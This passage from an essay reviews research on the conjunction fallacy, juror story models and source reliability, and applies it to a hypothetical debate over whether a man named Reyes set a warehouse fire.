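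Tversky and Kahneman wrote that an attorney who guesses at unknown facts, such as the motive or method of a crime, may strengthen the case by making it more coherent, "although such additions can only lower probability". They compared these guesses to the details that Pooh-Bah adds in *The Mikado* to "an otherwise bald and unconvincing narrative". The guesses can only lower the probability of the attorney's whole account, but they don't lower the probability of the charge itself, which could be true even if the guesses are wrong.

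### Belief in the outcome itself

A debater needs a story to make people believe the outcome itself, and the experiments on floods and diplomatic crises don't directly measure whether stories do this. The students who gave the earthquake and flood an average probability of 3.1% never estimated the chance of a flood from any cause. If they had followed the conjunction rule, their average estimate would have been at least 3.1%, but the experiments give little reason to assume they would have followed it.

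In one version of the Linda problem, Tversky and Kahneman had three groups each rate a different statement on a nine-point scale. The average ratings were 3.3 for "Linda is a bank teller", 4.5 for "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement", and 3.9 for a statement that she was a bank teller "whether or not" she was an active feminist. The third statement describes the same possibilities as the first, so mentioning a fitting detail raised the rating even though the statement didn't claim that the detail was true. However, Tversky and Kahneman suspected that some people took "whether or not" as a hint that Linda had some leaning towards feminism.

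In *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), Koehler reviewed experiments in which people explained or imagined a possibility, and found that doing so made them more confident that it was true. Koehler argued that to do the task, people temporarily assume that the possibility is true and ask how well it would account for the evidence. This assumption changes how they see the problem, how they weigh evidence and what information they look for. As a result, they become more confident in that possibility at the expense of reasonable alternatives.

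A judge who tries to follow the Reyes story may go through the same steps. She assumes that Reyes set the fire, so she reads the gaps in the maintenance records as pages he removed. She wonders whether a camera covered the loading door and does not ask how old the wiring was. When she stops assuming that he is guilty, the gaps still look suspicious and she still knows nothing about the wiring. On Koehler's account, any task that requires people to treat a claim as true raises their confidence in it, so even a judge who works through the story to check it could become more confident in it.

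In many of these experiments, people produced their own explanations, while a judge in a debate hears someone else's. That difference may not matter much, since Tešić and Hahn report that giving people an explanation for an event also consistently increases their confidence in it. They add that simplicity is one of the features that make explanations more believable. A long story with a separate cause for every event could therefore be less convincing than one in which a single motive explains everything.

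Honest debaters can use the effect too. Tversky and Kahneman noted that a plausible story of how someone else could have killed the victim may persuade a jury that there is reasonable doubt. Likewise, an account of how old wiring overheats in a warehouse could lead the judge to assume for a while that the fire was an accident.

### Listing the ways an outcome could happen

Tversky and Koehler offered a more general account in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, give the central formula:

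judged P(H, A) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

Here H is the claim, A is the alternative, and s is support, or how strong the evidence for a description seems to the person judging it. Support theory also assumes that "unpacking" H, or replacing it with a list of the cases it covers, can increase s(H) or leave it the same, because the list may bring forgotten cases to mind or make remembered ones more noticeable. In one experiment, people gave "death from homicide", as opposed to accidental death, a lower probability than "death from homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger", although the two descriptions cover the same deaths.

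An example with invented numbers for the warehouse fire shows how this could affect a debate. Suppose that "not an accident" starts with a support of 3 and "accident" with 7, so the judged probability that the fire was not an accident is 3/10, or 0.30. If the dishonest debater describes a resentful employee and raises support for "not an accident" to 5, that probability rises to 5/12, or about 0.42. If the honest debater then lists wiring, heaters and cigarettes and raises support for "accident" to 10, it falls to 5/15, or about 0.33.

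When there are only two possible answers, the formula makes their judged probabilities add up to 1, so whatever one debater gains the other loses. With more than two, the total can exceed 1. For example, one of three suspects must be guilty, and each has a support of 4. When people judge one suspect, they think of the other two only as "someone else", which might have a support of 6, although the two would have 8 if each were named. Each suspect then gets a judged probability of 4/10, and the three add up to 1.2. Asking whether Reyes did it would therefore favour the accusation more than asking a question that named every suspect.

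Later experiments cast doubt on the assumption that unpacking never reduces support. Hadjichristidis and colleagues had 162 first-year students in Britain and the United States judge short problems. One problem described Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves playing with her stuffed animals. Some students judged how likely it was that she hated some types of pets, as opposed to loving all pets. For others, the question named a typical case ("tarantulas or some other types of pets") or an atypical one ("horses or some other types of pets").

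| How the question described the event | Average judged probability |
|---|---|
| General description only | 56.2 |
| Typical case named | 57.3 |
| Atypical case named | 44.6 |

Naming a typical case barely changed the estimate, while naming an atypical one lowered it by more than 11 points. Students in two other groups memorized a list of words that included "tarantulas" or "horses" before they answered the general question. Their averages were 55.1 and 55.0, so an atypical case lowered the estimate only when it was part of the question.

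The researchers concluded that people already interpret a general description in terms of its typical cases, so a typical example adds nothing, while an atypical one makes them judge something that seems unlikely. The study used only eight problems and excluded one from the analysis, so it is weak evidence of how widely the effect holds. But Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) found the same pattern in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*. In *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, Macchi, Osherson and Krantz also found conditions in which people's probabilities for the separate cases added up to less than 1.

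Hadjichristidis and colleagues suggested a way to reconcile these findings. When people think about frequencies or reasons, they may add up the support for each case, so mentioning a case they had forgotten raises the total. For example, someone judging the chance that a trial will not end in a guilty verdict may forget that the jury could fail to agree. When people judge by similarity, they may average the support for the cases, so a poor match lowers the average. Other researchers had found that people gave "Linda is a journalist" more support than "Linda is a journalist or a realtor", which is what averaging would produce.

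So when a dishonest debater names a culprit, the judge could find arson more likely or less likely. If the judge had not considered that an employee might hold a grudge, the accusation against Reyes may make arson in general seem more likely. If Reyes were a contented supervisor a month from retirement, naming him could make arson seem less likely than if the debater had just said that someone set the fire. Giving a motive helps to make an unlikely suspect more believable.

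### How jurors use stories

Trials resemble debates more closely than these tasks do, because a juror hears two sides and must choose a verdict. In *Explanation-Based Decision Making* (1987), the psychologists Pennington and Hastie describe their story model of how jurors decide. In this model, jurors combine the evidence with their own knowledge to build a story about what happened, then look for the verdict that best matches it. They rely on the story more than on the separate pieces of evidence.

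Jurors supply many of a story's details themselves. An article from the Geophysical Institute in Alaska describes a study in which psychologists showed mock jurors a film of a re-enacted murder trial and interviewed them about their verdicts. Of the events the jurors mentioned in explaining their decisions, 45% had not been in the testimony. These events came from the jurors' experience and their assumptions about human nature and the people in the case. A judge may therefore fill gaps in a debater's story, even without prompting.

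*The O.J. Simpson Stories* (Hastie and Pennington, 1996) describes what makes jurors accept a story and feel confident in it. One factor is coverage, the share of the evidence that the story accounts for. Another is coherence, which depends partly on how complete the story is. A story is less complete if the links between its events are missing or depend on coincidence, so motives and plans help by connecting the events. The last factor is uniqueness, since jurors are less confident in a story if another one also seems coherent.

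The prosecution's story in the Simpson trial shows how a guessed motive can increase a story's coverage of the evidence. Witnesses had described Simpson as cheerful on the evening of the two killings, which might seem to count in his favour. In the prosecution's account, as Hastie and Pennington retell it, his mood had improved because he had decided to kill his former wife, which solved his "problems". The defence used the same cheerfulness in a story about an ordinary evening before a flight. The jury acquitted him, but the defence had also attacked the police and the laboratory work, so the verdict is weak evidence about the value of that detail.

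Pennington and Hastie first looked for signs that mock jurors build stories without being asked to. OnFiction's *Juries and Stories* (2011) describes an experiment based on the real trial of Johnson, who had killed Caldwell. After reading 119 statements and giving a verdict, people took a surprise memory test. Those who had voted guilty remembered more of the statements from the prosecution's story, and also claimed to remember more statements that followed from that story but had never appeared. People who had voted not guilty showed the same pattern for the defence's story.

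This result doesn't show that the stories caused the verdicts, because people might have chosen a verdict first and then built a story to justify it. Pennington and Hastie therefore varied how easy it was to build each story. They had 130 college students listen to a recorded summary of the same trial, with 50 sentences of evidence for the prosecution followed by 50 for the defence. Each side's evidence came either in "story order", which followed the order of the original events, or in "witness order", which followed the testimony at the trial. The students then chose between murder and not guilty.

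| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% guilty | 78% guilty |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% guilty | 63% guilty |

With the same 100 sentences, the share of guilty verdicts ranged from 31% to 78%. When both sides used the same order, the results were close, at 59% and 63%. If participants were evenly divided, each group had only about 32 people, so the individual percentages are rough, but the gap between the extremes is large. OnFiction also reports that people were most confident in their verdicts when the evidence came in story order.

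Pennington and Hastie's experiment is the best evidence in this section that a story can change the answer people choose as well as how they rate the story. However, they changed only the order of the sentences, and neither side could invent details. The experiment supports the claim that a coherent account is persuasive, but it doesn't show how much more persuasive an invented motive would make an account that was already easy to follow.

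In *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, Hastie and Pennington conclude that jurors give too little weight to the credibility of a story's sources and to the strength of the inferences that support it. If judges of debates do the same, they may accept Reyes's movements at 11:25 and 11:40 because the times fit together, without asking how the debater could know them. Hastie and Pennington also observed four trial judges working through two of the cases they had given to mock jurors. The trial judges built stories too, but spent much more time than the jurors on credibility and on the steps between evidence and conclusion. Four people are too few to establish a difference, but the result gives some reason to think practice helps.

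Hastie and Pennington acknowledge other limits to the research. It mainly concerned criminal trials and left out cases likely to provoke strong emotion or prejudice, and a few mock jurors did not seem to follow the full process. Hastie's *What's the story?* (2008) describes later work on civil cases in which 20 students thought aloud while deciding whether a company should pay punitive damages. Fifteen relied mainly on a story about what had happened, and they usually explained the company's conduct by its motives, most often greed.

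Hastie also reports a finding by McKenzie, Lee and Chen (2002) that mock jurors returned more guilty verdicts when the defence offered a weak story than when it offered none. They also found that the weak defence made a weak prosecution story seem stronger. If judges of debates respond the same way, an honest debater who answers the Reyes story with a weak story about the wiring could do worse than one who only points out flaws in the accusation.

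## Rival explanations of the conjunction fallacy

Tversky and Kahneman traced the conjunction fallacy to resemblance and causal links. Other researchers think that people understand the question differently from the experimenter, that they report how strongly the evidence supports a claim instead of how probable it is, or that they reason soundly from noisy memories. These explanations lead to different predictions about which details would sway the judge of a debate and whether a better-worded question would prevent the fallacy.

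### The meaning of "probable"

"Probable" has several meanings in everyday speech. In *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999) note that dictionaries connect it with "plausible" and "credible" as well as with likelihood. They argue that people choose among these meanings by assuming that a speaker says only what is relevant, a conversational rule that the philosopher Paul Grice proposed.

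If "probable" has its mathematical meaning, the sketch of Linda is irrelevant, because the conjunction rule gives the same answer whatever she is like. A student who assumes that the experimenter included the sketch for a reason will look for a reading of the question that uses it, such as "Which statement is more plausible?" The longer statement may well be the right answer to that question.

Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked 18 students in Munich to rank the statements about Linda, then explain "probability" to an imaginary person who spoke little German. Fifteen broke the conjunction rule. The 18 students produced 39 paraphrases, of which only seven were mathematical. Twelve of the 15 students who broke the rule gave no mathematical paraphrase, compared with one of the three who followed it. This fits the theory, but the students had already ranked the statements, so some may have chosen a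 paraphrase that suited their answer.

Hertwig and Gigerenzer tested the theory more directly in a second experiment. If students break the rule because they want to use the sketch, letting them use it beforehand should reduce errors. The researchers had some students in Salzburg first rate how typical Linda was of each group. Afterwards 59% of them broke the rule, compared with 88% of students who had no typicality question. Among students who thought aloud as they worked, the figures were 27% and 82%. The researchers could not explain why the effect was larger among these students.

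This result doesn't decide between the two theories. Tversky and Kahneman also believed that some people fail to distinguish probability from resemblance, and answering a question about each could help those people see the difference.

### The meaning of the statements

Some students may take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller and not a feminist, because it appears next to a statement about a feminist bank teller. The two statements would then be mutually exclusive, and the conjunction rule would not apply. Hertwig and Gigerenzer report an experiment by Dulany and Hilton (1991) in which 32 of 61 people ranked the longer statement higher. When asked how they had understood the shorter one, 16 of those 32 said they had read it as suggesting something about Linda's feminism. Only the other 16, or 26% of the whole group, had clearly made an error.

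Tversky and Kahneman had already tested for this misreading by asking 119 students to rate the probability of each statement on a scale from 1 to 9. It makes sense to rate two claims separately even when one includes the other, so these students had no reason to read "and not a feminist" into the shorter statement. The average rating was 3.5 for the bank teller statement and 5.6 for the feminist bank teller statement, and 82% of the students rated the longer statement higher.

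They also reworded the shorter statement to say that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the feminist movement. Of 75 students, 57% still rated the longer statement higher, and only 16% rated it lower. Hertwig and Gigerenzer point out that 57% is well below the 89% found with the original list, which suggests that the misreading explains some of the errors.

Experiments with similar wording have given different results on how many people misread the shorter statement. When Macdonald and Gilhooly (1990) wrote that Linda "may or may not be" active in the feminist movement, and asked what would be true of her in ten years, the error rate fell from 75% to 21%. Agnoli and Krantz (1989) tried a similar phrase and found no such drop. Hertwig and Gigerenzer put the share of people who misread the statement at between 20% and 50%.

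The tennis problem allows a more direct check. Most people ranked "Borg will lose the first set but win the match" above "Borg will lose the first set". Tversky and Kahneman gave 56 other students a series of possible match results, such as lost-won-won-lost-won, and asked which statements each result fitted. Almost all the students accepted "Borg will lose the first set" whether he went on to win or lose the match. They accepted the longer statement only when both halves were true. Sorting results may encourage a more literal reading than ranking predictions does, but the students clearly understood the statements.

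The Borg problem also counts against the explanation that people may misread the task and judge how likely the description would be if the statement were true. Under that reading, the longer statement would be the correct choice in the Linda problem, because a feminist bank teller is more likely than bank tellers in general to have Linda's history. But no one could sensibly judge how likely Borg was to reach the final given how the final turned out.

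The bet on the coloured die used neither "probable" nor "and", yet most students preferred GRGRRR to RGRRR. In another version, the extra green came at the end, so both sequences began with the same five colours. The longer sequence still received 63% of the choices.

Hertwig and Gigerenzer answer with Macdonald's (1986) suggestion that students thought they were betting on the number of greens and reds, in any order. The longer sequence would then be the better bet, because the probability of two greens and four reds in six rolls is 0.082, while the probability of one green and four reds in five rolls is 0.041. However, the instructions promised payment only if the chosen sequence appeared on successive rolls, so the students would have had to overlook that condition.

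Misreading probably explains some, but not all, of the errors in the Linda problem. Tentori, Bonini and Osherson checked how people understood "and" in similar problems. Most took it to mean that both things were true, and they still tended to commit the fallacy.

### Counting cases

In the heart attack survey, students made far fewer errors when they counted cases among 100 men instead of estimating percentages. Tversky and Kahneman thought this was because counting led students to picture one group inside another. Hertwig and Gigerenzer argued instead that "how many" has only a mathematical meaning, so students could not misread it as a question about plausibility.

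To separate the two explanations, Hertwig and Gigerenzer independently varied whether the problem mentioned a group and whether it asked for a count. They gave each version to about 24 students in Salzburg.

| Version of the Linda problem | Broke the conjunction rule |
|---|---|
| How many of 200 women with Linda's features? | 13% |
| Sketch of Linda alone, then how many of 200 women like her? | 20% |
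| Sketch of Linda alone, then how many women like her, with no total given? | 16% |
| Linda picked at random from 200 women with these features: what is the probability? | 67% |

Asking students for a count reduced errors even when the question gave no total. Mentioning 200 women but asking for a probability reduced errors much less. This supports Hertwig and Gigerenzer's explanation over Tversky and Kahneman's. But students asked to count women may also picture a group more readily than students asked to judge a single woman, so the experiment doesn't completely separate the two explanations.

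Asking for counts doesn't prevent the error when people see only one of the categories. Tversky and Kahneman asked students how many seven-letter words in four pages of a novel would end in "ing", and asked other students how many would have "n" as the sixth letter. Every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter, yet the median estimates were 13.4 for "ing" and 4.7 for "n", because people find it easier to think of words by their endings. When Hertwig and Gigerenzer repeated the test, only 26% of the students who estimated both numbers gave a higher one for "ing". Students who estimated just one number reproduced the error, with averages of 425 for "ing" and 212 for "n".

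The two sides then designed three experiments together, with Mellers as the arbiter, and reported them in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001). Hertwig believed that some people take "bank tellers and feminists" to mean everyone in either group, as they would "friends and colleagues" in "We invited friends and colleagues". In an earlier study he ran in Munich, 30% of the people who judged such a phrase spontaneously asked which meaning was intended. He predicted that changing the wording to "bank tellers and are feminists" would remove the error, while Kahneman predicted that it would not.

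Each participant judged one description of Linda. In some experiments, participants also judged filler categories, such as high school teachers. The table shows the average estimates out of 100.

| Description | Experiment 1: one filler | Experiment 2: no fillers | Experiment 3: five fillers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers and feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
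| Bank tellers and are feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

Hertwig's prediction held only when there were no fillers. Kahneman wrote that this result completely surprised him. He suggested that people who saw a single category read it carefully and noticed that "and are" narrowed it, while people who compared several categories relied on a general picture of each. Hertwig pointed out that the five fillers had lowered the estimate for bank tellers but barely changed the one for the conjunction. In his view, an experimenter could make the error appear or disappear by choosing the fillers.

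Hertwig's wording did not have the expected effect in the large replication by Chandrashekar and colleagues, even though the study used no fillers. The average estimate was 19.55 for "bank tellers and are feminists", slightly above the 18.80 for "bank tellers and feminists". An ambiguous "and" is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the error in the Linda problem.

Together, these studies show that asking for counts greatly reduces the error when people judge both claims, but reduces it much less when they judge only one.

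### How much the evidence supports a claim

In another explanation, people make a real error, but its cause is different. When asked how probable a claim is given some evidence, they may instead report how much the evidence raises the claim's probability, which is called inductive confirmation.

Suppose that before reading the sketch, a student thinks a woman of Linda's age has a 0.02 probability of being a bank teller and a 0.002 probability of being a feminist bank teller. The sketch lowers the first figure to 0.01 and raises the second to 0.008. It makes "feminist bank teller" four times as probable and "bank teller" half as probable, so it supports the longer claim and counts against the shorter one. The longer claim is still less probable than the shorter one.

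A short calculation shows where the support comes from. Let B be "bank teller", A "feminist" and E the sketch. Then

P(A and B | E) / P(A and B) = [P(B | E) / P(B)] × [P(A | B and E) / P(A | B)]

In the example, the share of feminists among bank tellers is 0.1 before the sketch and 0.8 after it, so the last factor is 8. The factor for "bank teller" is 0.5, so the conjunction becomes 0.5 × 8 = 4 times as probable as before. If support is the ratio of the new probability to the old one, the conjunction gains more support than B whenever the evidence makes the added detail more probable among people who fit B.

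Crupi, Fitelson and Tentori (2008), in *Probability, confirmation, and the conjunction fallacy*, gave the general proof. The result holds when support is measured as a ratio and also for other common measures. They did not use it to excuse the fallacy, since a well-supported claim can still be improbable.

The confirmation account predicts that people will commit the fallacy more often when the evidence supports the added detail, even if another detail would be more probable. Suppose a man has a degree in marine biology, and people judge how likely he is to be a chess champion. The added detail could be that he dives at weekends or that he owns a kettle. He is more likely to own a kettle, but his degree makes only the diving more likely, and considerably so. If people respond to confirmation, the diving should therefore produce more conjunction fallacies than the kettle. It should produce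 fewer if they average the probabilities of the two parts or make random errors.

Tentori, Crupi and Russo (2013) ran four studies that varied the probability of the added detail separately from its confirmation, which is how much the evidence raises that probability. In all four, confirmation predicted the fallacy better than probability did. People made fewer errors when the added detail was very probable but the evidence did not make it more probable.

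Three earlier experiments, which Schupbach (2012) reported in *Is the conjunction fallacy tied to probabilistic confirmation?*, had been less favourable to the account that Crupi and colleagues had proposed. He found cases that met the account's conditions but in which people tended not to commit the fallacy, and concluded that confirmation was at best a weak cause. Tentori and Crupi replied that his results, correctly interpreted, did not undermine their account, and reported new data in its favour.

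The later studies have a different weakness because their confirmed details were also the relevant ones. Someone who hears that a man has a degree in marine biology may wonder what he does with it, and learning that he dives helps to answer that question, while learning that he owns a kettle does not. *The conjunction fallacy* (Chung, Dorst and Mandelkern, 2023) adapted the design of Tentori and colleagues to make a detail relevant without changing its probability or how strongly the evidence confirmed it. The fallacy became more common in both experiments. Relevance therefore seems to matter in its own right, although confirmation may also matter.

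### Sound reasoning from noisy samples

Costello and Watts (2014) proposed that people estimate probabilities in a sound way but make random mistakes. In their model, a person recalls a sample of cases and counts those that fit the claim. Each time, there is a small probability d of misreading the case, so that one that fits counts as one that doesn't, or the reverse. A claim with probability P(A) then gets an average estimate of

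(1 − d) × P(A) + d × (1 − P(A)) = (1 − 2d) × P(A) + d

The first term covers the cases that fit and that the person reads correctly, and the second covers the cases that don't fit but that the person misreads as fitting. If d is 0.1, a true probability of 0.05 becomes an average estimate of 0.14. Noise pulls estimates towards one half, so people overestimate rare events and underestimate common ones.

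Suppose the probability is 0.05 for "bank teller" and 0.04 for "feminist bank teller". The average estimates are 0.14 and 0.132, which are in the right order, but single estimates vary around these averages. If a person draws a separate sample of 20 cases for each claim, the estimate for the conjunction will be higher about 38% of the time, lower about 44%, and equal otherwise. A person could therefore commit the fallacy without any tendency to prefer detailed claims.

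The model explains why some combinations of estimates are more accurate than others. For any two events, P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) equals zero. The noise adds d twice and subtracts it twice, so d cancels and people's estimates for this combination should still average zero. Costello and Watts found averages close to zero when they asked people about everyday events such as the weather. If people judged only by resemblance, there would be no obvious reason for their estimates to satisfy this equation.

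The Linda problem is harder for the model to explain. When d is the same for a conjunction and one of its parts, the average estimate for the conjunction can't be higher than the average for the part, and the fallacy can't occur in more than half of the comparisons. The model can produce the higher rates seen in the Linda problem if people make more mistakes about conjunctions. With d at 0.15 for "feminist bank teller", the average estimate for that description rises to 0.178, above the 0.14 for "bank teller".

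In the large replication, the average estimate was about nine women in 100 higher for the conjunction than for bank tellers alone. According to the formula, extra noise could explain this gap only if people misread cases at least nine percentage points more often for the conjunction. The same participants showed no conjunction error in the James problem, so the extra noise would have to depend on the sketch as well as on the length of the claim, which makes it look less like random error. Tversky and Kahneman had rejected this type of explanation in 1983, writing that the evidence did not support a "truth plus error" model.

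Sampling models give a different reason for the same pull towards one half. In *The Bayesian Sampler*, Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020) propose that people imagine a small number of cases and then allow for the smallness of the sample. If k of N imagined cases fit a claim, the estimate is

(k + β) / (N + 2β)

where β sets the size of the allowance. With β at 1, someone who imagines eight cases and finds none that fit would answer 1/10 instead of zero.

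The pull toward 0.5 is stronger for small samples, and people may imagine fewer cases for a complicated claim. Suppose "bank teller" has a probability of 0.05 and "feminist bank teller" has a probability of 0.04, and someone imagines 18 cases for the first but only eight for the second. Their estimates would average 1.9/20 = 0.095 and 1.32/10 = 0.132, so the conjunction seems more probable. In this version, detail raises an estimate because it makes the claim harder to think through. That alone would not explain why a fitting detail raises the estimate more than a clashing one.

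### Models borrowed from quantum theory

Some researchers model the fallacy with the mathematics of quantum theory because it allows one judgment to change the state of mind in which a person makes the next. They don't claim that the brain relies on quantum physics.

Suppose a reader would accept "bank teller" with probability 0.1 if asked directly. If she first considers "feminist", she accepts it with probability 0.9. Thinking about feminism then brings to mind a wider range of jobs that Linda might have taken, so the reader accepts "bank teller" with probability 0.2. She accepts both with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, which is higher than the 0.1 for "bank teller" alone.

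Tentori and Crupi (2013), in *Why quantum probability does not explain the conjunction fallacy*, argue that existing findings either contradict the quantum probability account or give it only limited support. Costello (2018) tested competing predictions about when the fallacy occurs, and the results favoured the noise model over the quantum one.

The conjunction fallacy alone gives no reason to prefer quantum mathematics to a simpler model in which each judgment can change a person's state of mind. Tull and Ozawa (2026), in *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories*, prove that an ordinary probabilistic model of this kind can reproduce essentially any data from a series of judgments. The example above uses only ordinary multiplication. Standard models in which judgments leave the mind unchanged can't produce these effects. The proof covers only what models can fit, so it doesn't show that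 people's minds change in this way.

### What the explanations predict for a judge

None of these experiments involved a debate, but each explanation has consequences for a judge deciding whether Daniel Reyes set the warehouse fire or faulty wiring started it.

If misreading causes most of the errors, the judge's instructions matter a great deal. A judge asked to pick the "more convincing" or "more plausible" answer may correctly choose the Reyes story and still be wrong about the fire. Asking which answer is true should remove much of the advantage of detail. However, the replication with counts suggests that some of the advantage would remain, because people who saw the detailed category alone still gave it a higher estimate, even when the question was clear.

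Asking a judge for counts could also help. The judge could estimate how many of 100 similar warehouse fires were arson, then how many were arson by an employee with a grudge. Making both estimates would show the judge that the second group lies inside the first. Estimating only the second number would help less. The exercise also depends on which fires count as similar, and the debaters would have reason to argue about that.

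On the confirmation account, the most useful details for a dishonest debater are those that the accepted evidence makes more probable. If both sides agree that Reyes received a dismissal letter on Monday, the letter supports the claim that he wanted revenge. It doesn't support the claim that he carried a torch, even though a night supervisor probably would. The precise time of 11:40 also gets no support unless some record points to it. The judge would go wrong by treating a large rise in probability as a high probability, so it should help if the judge writes down how common arson is before the debate begins. A clearer definition of "probable" would help only if it led the judge to think about that base rate.

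The findings on relevance suggest another tactic. A debater could ask who stood to gain from the fire before mentioning the dismissal. The motive would be as probable as before, but it would answer a question already in the judge's mind. If Chung and colleagues are right, the motive should then make the accusation more persuasive.

If the noise model is right, a dishonest debater can exploit the fallacy less. Suppose again that the whole Reyes story has a probability of about 0.02 and "not an accident" has one of 0.30. With d at 0.1, a judge's average estimates would be 0.116 and 0.34. On average, the judge would greatly overestimate the story's probability, but would still rate it below the answer it supports and think an accident more likely than not. Random errors would sometimes reverse the order of the two estimates, but averaging the estimates of many judges would remove most of these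 reversals. If resemblance or confirmation causes the errors instead, most judges will err in the same direction, and adding more judges will not help.

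## Detail as a sign that a speaker is truthful

A listener who trusts a witness's detailed account more than a bare one may be reasoning well. The conjunction rule applies to two claims judged on the same information, but a listener who hears a detailed account has different information from one who hears a bare account, because how much a witness says is evidence about whether the witness knows anything.

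### Reports and events

Suppose investigators interview people who were near the warehouse when the fire began, and half of them saw it start. Of the people who saw it, 80% give many details. Of those who didn't, 30% do so anyway, because they guess or repeat what they have heard.

Among 100 such people, 40 of the 50 who saw the fire start give a detailed account, and so do 15 of the 50 who didn't. So about 73% of the detailed accounts (40 of 55) come from people who saw it, compared with about 22% of the sparse accounts (10 of 45). An investigator who hears many details should therefore go from 50% to about 73% confidence that the speaker saw the fire start.

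The general rule is

odds after the report = odds before it × P(detail | saw it) / P(detail | did not see it)

The odds start at 1 to 1 and rise to 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7 to 1. How much they change depends only on the ratio of the two rates. If inventing detail takes no effort and carries no risk, people who saw nothing may offer as much of it as people who saw something. If both rates are 80%, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 50%.

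All of this is consistent with the conjunction rule. Suppose every witness says that a man ran from the loading door. Witnesses who saw the fire start are always right about the man, and the others are right 20% of the time. The probability that a man ran is then 0.78 after a detailed account and 0.38 after a sparse one. Suppose also that witnesses who saw the fire start get all their details right 75% of the time, while the others never do. The probability that a detailed account is entirely true is then 0.55, which is lower than the 0.78 probability that a man ran, as the rule requires.

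That is higher than the 0.38 for the bare claim from a witness who said little else. A listener can therefore find one person's whole long story more probable than another person's short one. She would break the conjunction rule only if, after hearing the long story, she thought the whole of it more probable than the part about the man.

Philosophers drew the same distinction in a dispute over whether coherence is a sign of truth. Klein and Warfield argued in 1994 that it isn't, because adding an explanation to a set of claims can make the set more coherent but less likely to be entirely true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* illustrates their argument with an animal called Tweety. Jane says that Tweety is a bird, and Carl says that Tweety cannot fly. These claims fit together badly until Rick says that Tweety is a penguin. The three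 claims are more coherent than the first two, but they are less likely to all be true.

Bovens and Olsson replied in 2002 that this comparison leaves out some of the evidence, since the listener also knows that Rick said Tweety is a penguin. In an invented example, before anyone speaks, there is a 1% chance that Tweety is a penguin and a 0.5% chance that Tweety is another kind of flightless bird. Otherwise, Tweety is either a bird that flies or a flightless animal that isn't a bird. Each person makes their claim nine times in ten if it is true and one time in ten if it is false. After Jane and Carl have spoken, the probability that Tweety is a flightless bird is about 12%. After Rick has also spoken, the probability that Tweety is a penguin, and so that all three claims are true, is about 44%.

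### What a claim reveals about its source

Rick was a separate source, but a single speaker's claims can also change how much a listener trusts that speaker. Bovens and Hartmann (2003) used this to argue that some people who seem to commit the conjunction fallacy are reasoning correctly. *Unreliable Sources and the Conjunction Fallacy* (Jarvstad and Hahn, 2009) describes their model and tests it.

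In the model, a reliable source asserts a claim exactly when it is true. An unreliable source ignores the truth and asserts any claim with probability a. The listener begins with a probability ρ that the source is reliable. Let U be an unlikely claim with prior probability u, and L a likely claim with prior probability l, with the two independent of each other. Then

P(U | source asserts U) = u(ρ + a(1 − ρ)) / (uρ + a(1 − ρ))

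P(L and U | source asserts both) = lu(ρ + a²(1 − ρ)) / (luρ + a²(1 − ρ))

Suppose Bill, the unimaginative man from the earlier experiments, has a 0.9 probability of being an accountant and a 0.1 probability of playing jazz, and that ρ and a are both 0.5. If the source says only that Bill plays jazz, the listener should give that claim a probability of 25%. If the source says that he is an accountant who plays jazz, the listener should give the whole statement a probability of 33%.

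The difference comes from how much the listener trusts the source. The probability that the source is reliable falls from 50% to 17% if the source makes the surprising claim about jazz alone, but only to 26% if it also makes the unsurprising claim about accountancy. The conjunction rule still holds, because a listener who has heard both claims should give the jazz claim by itself a probability of 34%, which is at least as high as the probability that both claims are true.

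This result depends heavily on a. If an unreliable source would assert anything (a = 1), the figures become 18.2% for the jazz claim alone and 16.5% for the pair. The extra claim now counts slightly against the speaker, because an unreliable source would make it whether or not it were true, while a reliable source could make it only if it were true. A debater that invents supporting details whenever they might help is closer to this case than to a = 0.5.

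Jarvstad and Hahn tested the model by asking 60 undergraduates at Cardiff University how much they would believe various statements about Bill if someone told them. One group of 20 rated a conjunction of a likely and an unlikely claim. For the other groups, they added either another claim meant to be likely or another unlikely one, such as "Bill surfs for a hobby". According to the model, adding the likely claim should make the fallacy more common, and adding the unlikely one should make it rarer.

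The fallacy rate was 60% with no addition, 60% with the likely addition and 45% with the unlikely one, and the differences were not statistically significant. The test was weak, partly because students did not rate the "likely" addition reliably above the middle of the scale. But the model also did no better than chance at identifying which students would commit the fallacy, classifying 30 of 60 correctly. A simple average of each student's ratings classified 37 correctly.

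*Source Reliability and the Conjunction Fallacy* (Jarvstad and Hahn, 2011) reports three further experiments, which gave the model little more support. Adding statements again did not change the fallacy rate as predicted. The model also implied that people would commit the fallacy more often when the statements came from reliable sources, but they did not. In one experiment, however, people did judge a source's reliability by how likely its statements seemed, in a way that fits the model. So people make this inference about speakers, but it probably doesn't explain most answers to the Linda problem.

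Judging a source by how likely its claims seem gives precise details no value in themselves. Before anyone speaks, it is very improbable that Daniel Reyes switched off the alarm panel at exactly 11:25, but it is also very improbable that a liar inventing a time would choose 11:25. These two small probabilities may roughly cancel, so a precise time need not make the speaker seem either honest or dishonest. A precise time is useful evidence of honesty if people who know the time are more willing to state one than people who don't.

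### Agreement between separate witnesses

Coherence is stronger evidence when the parts of a story come from different people. The philosopher C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that even rather unreliable witnesses can establish an unlikely story if they tell it independently, because false witnesses could have told so many other stories that they would be unlikely to agree.

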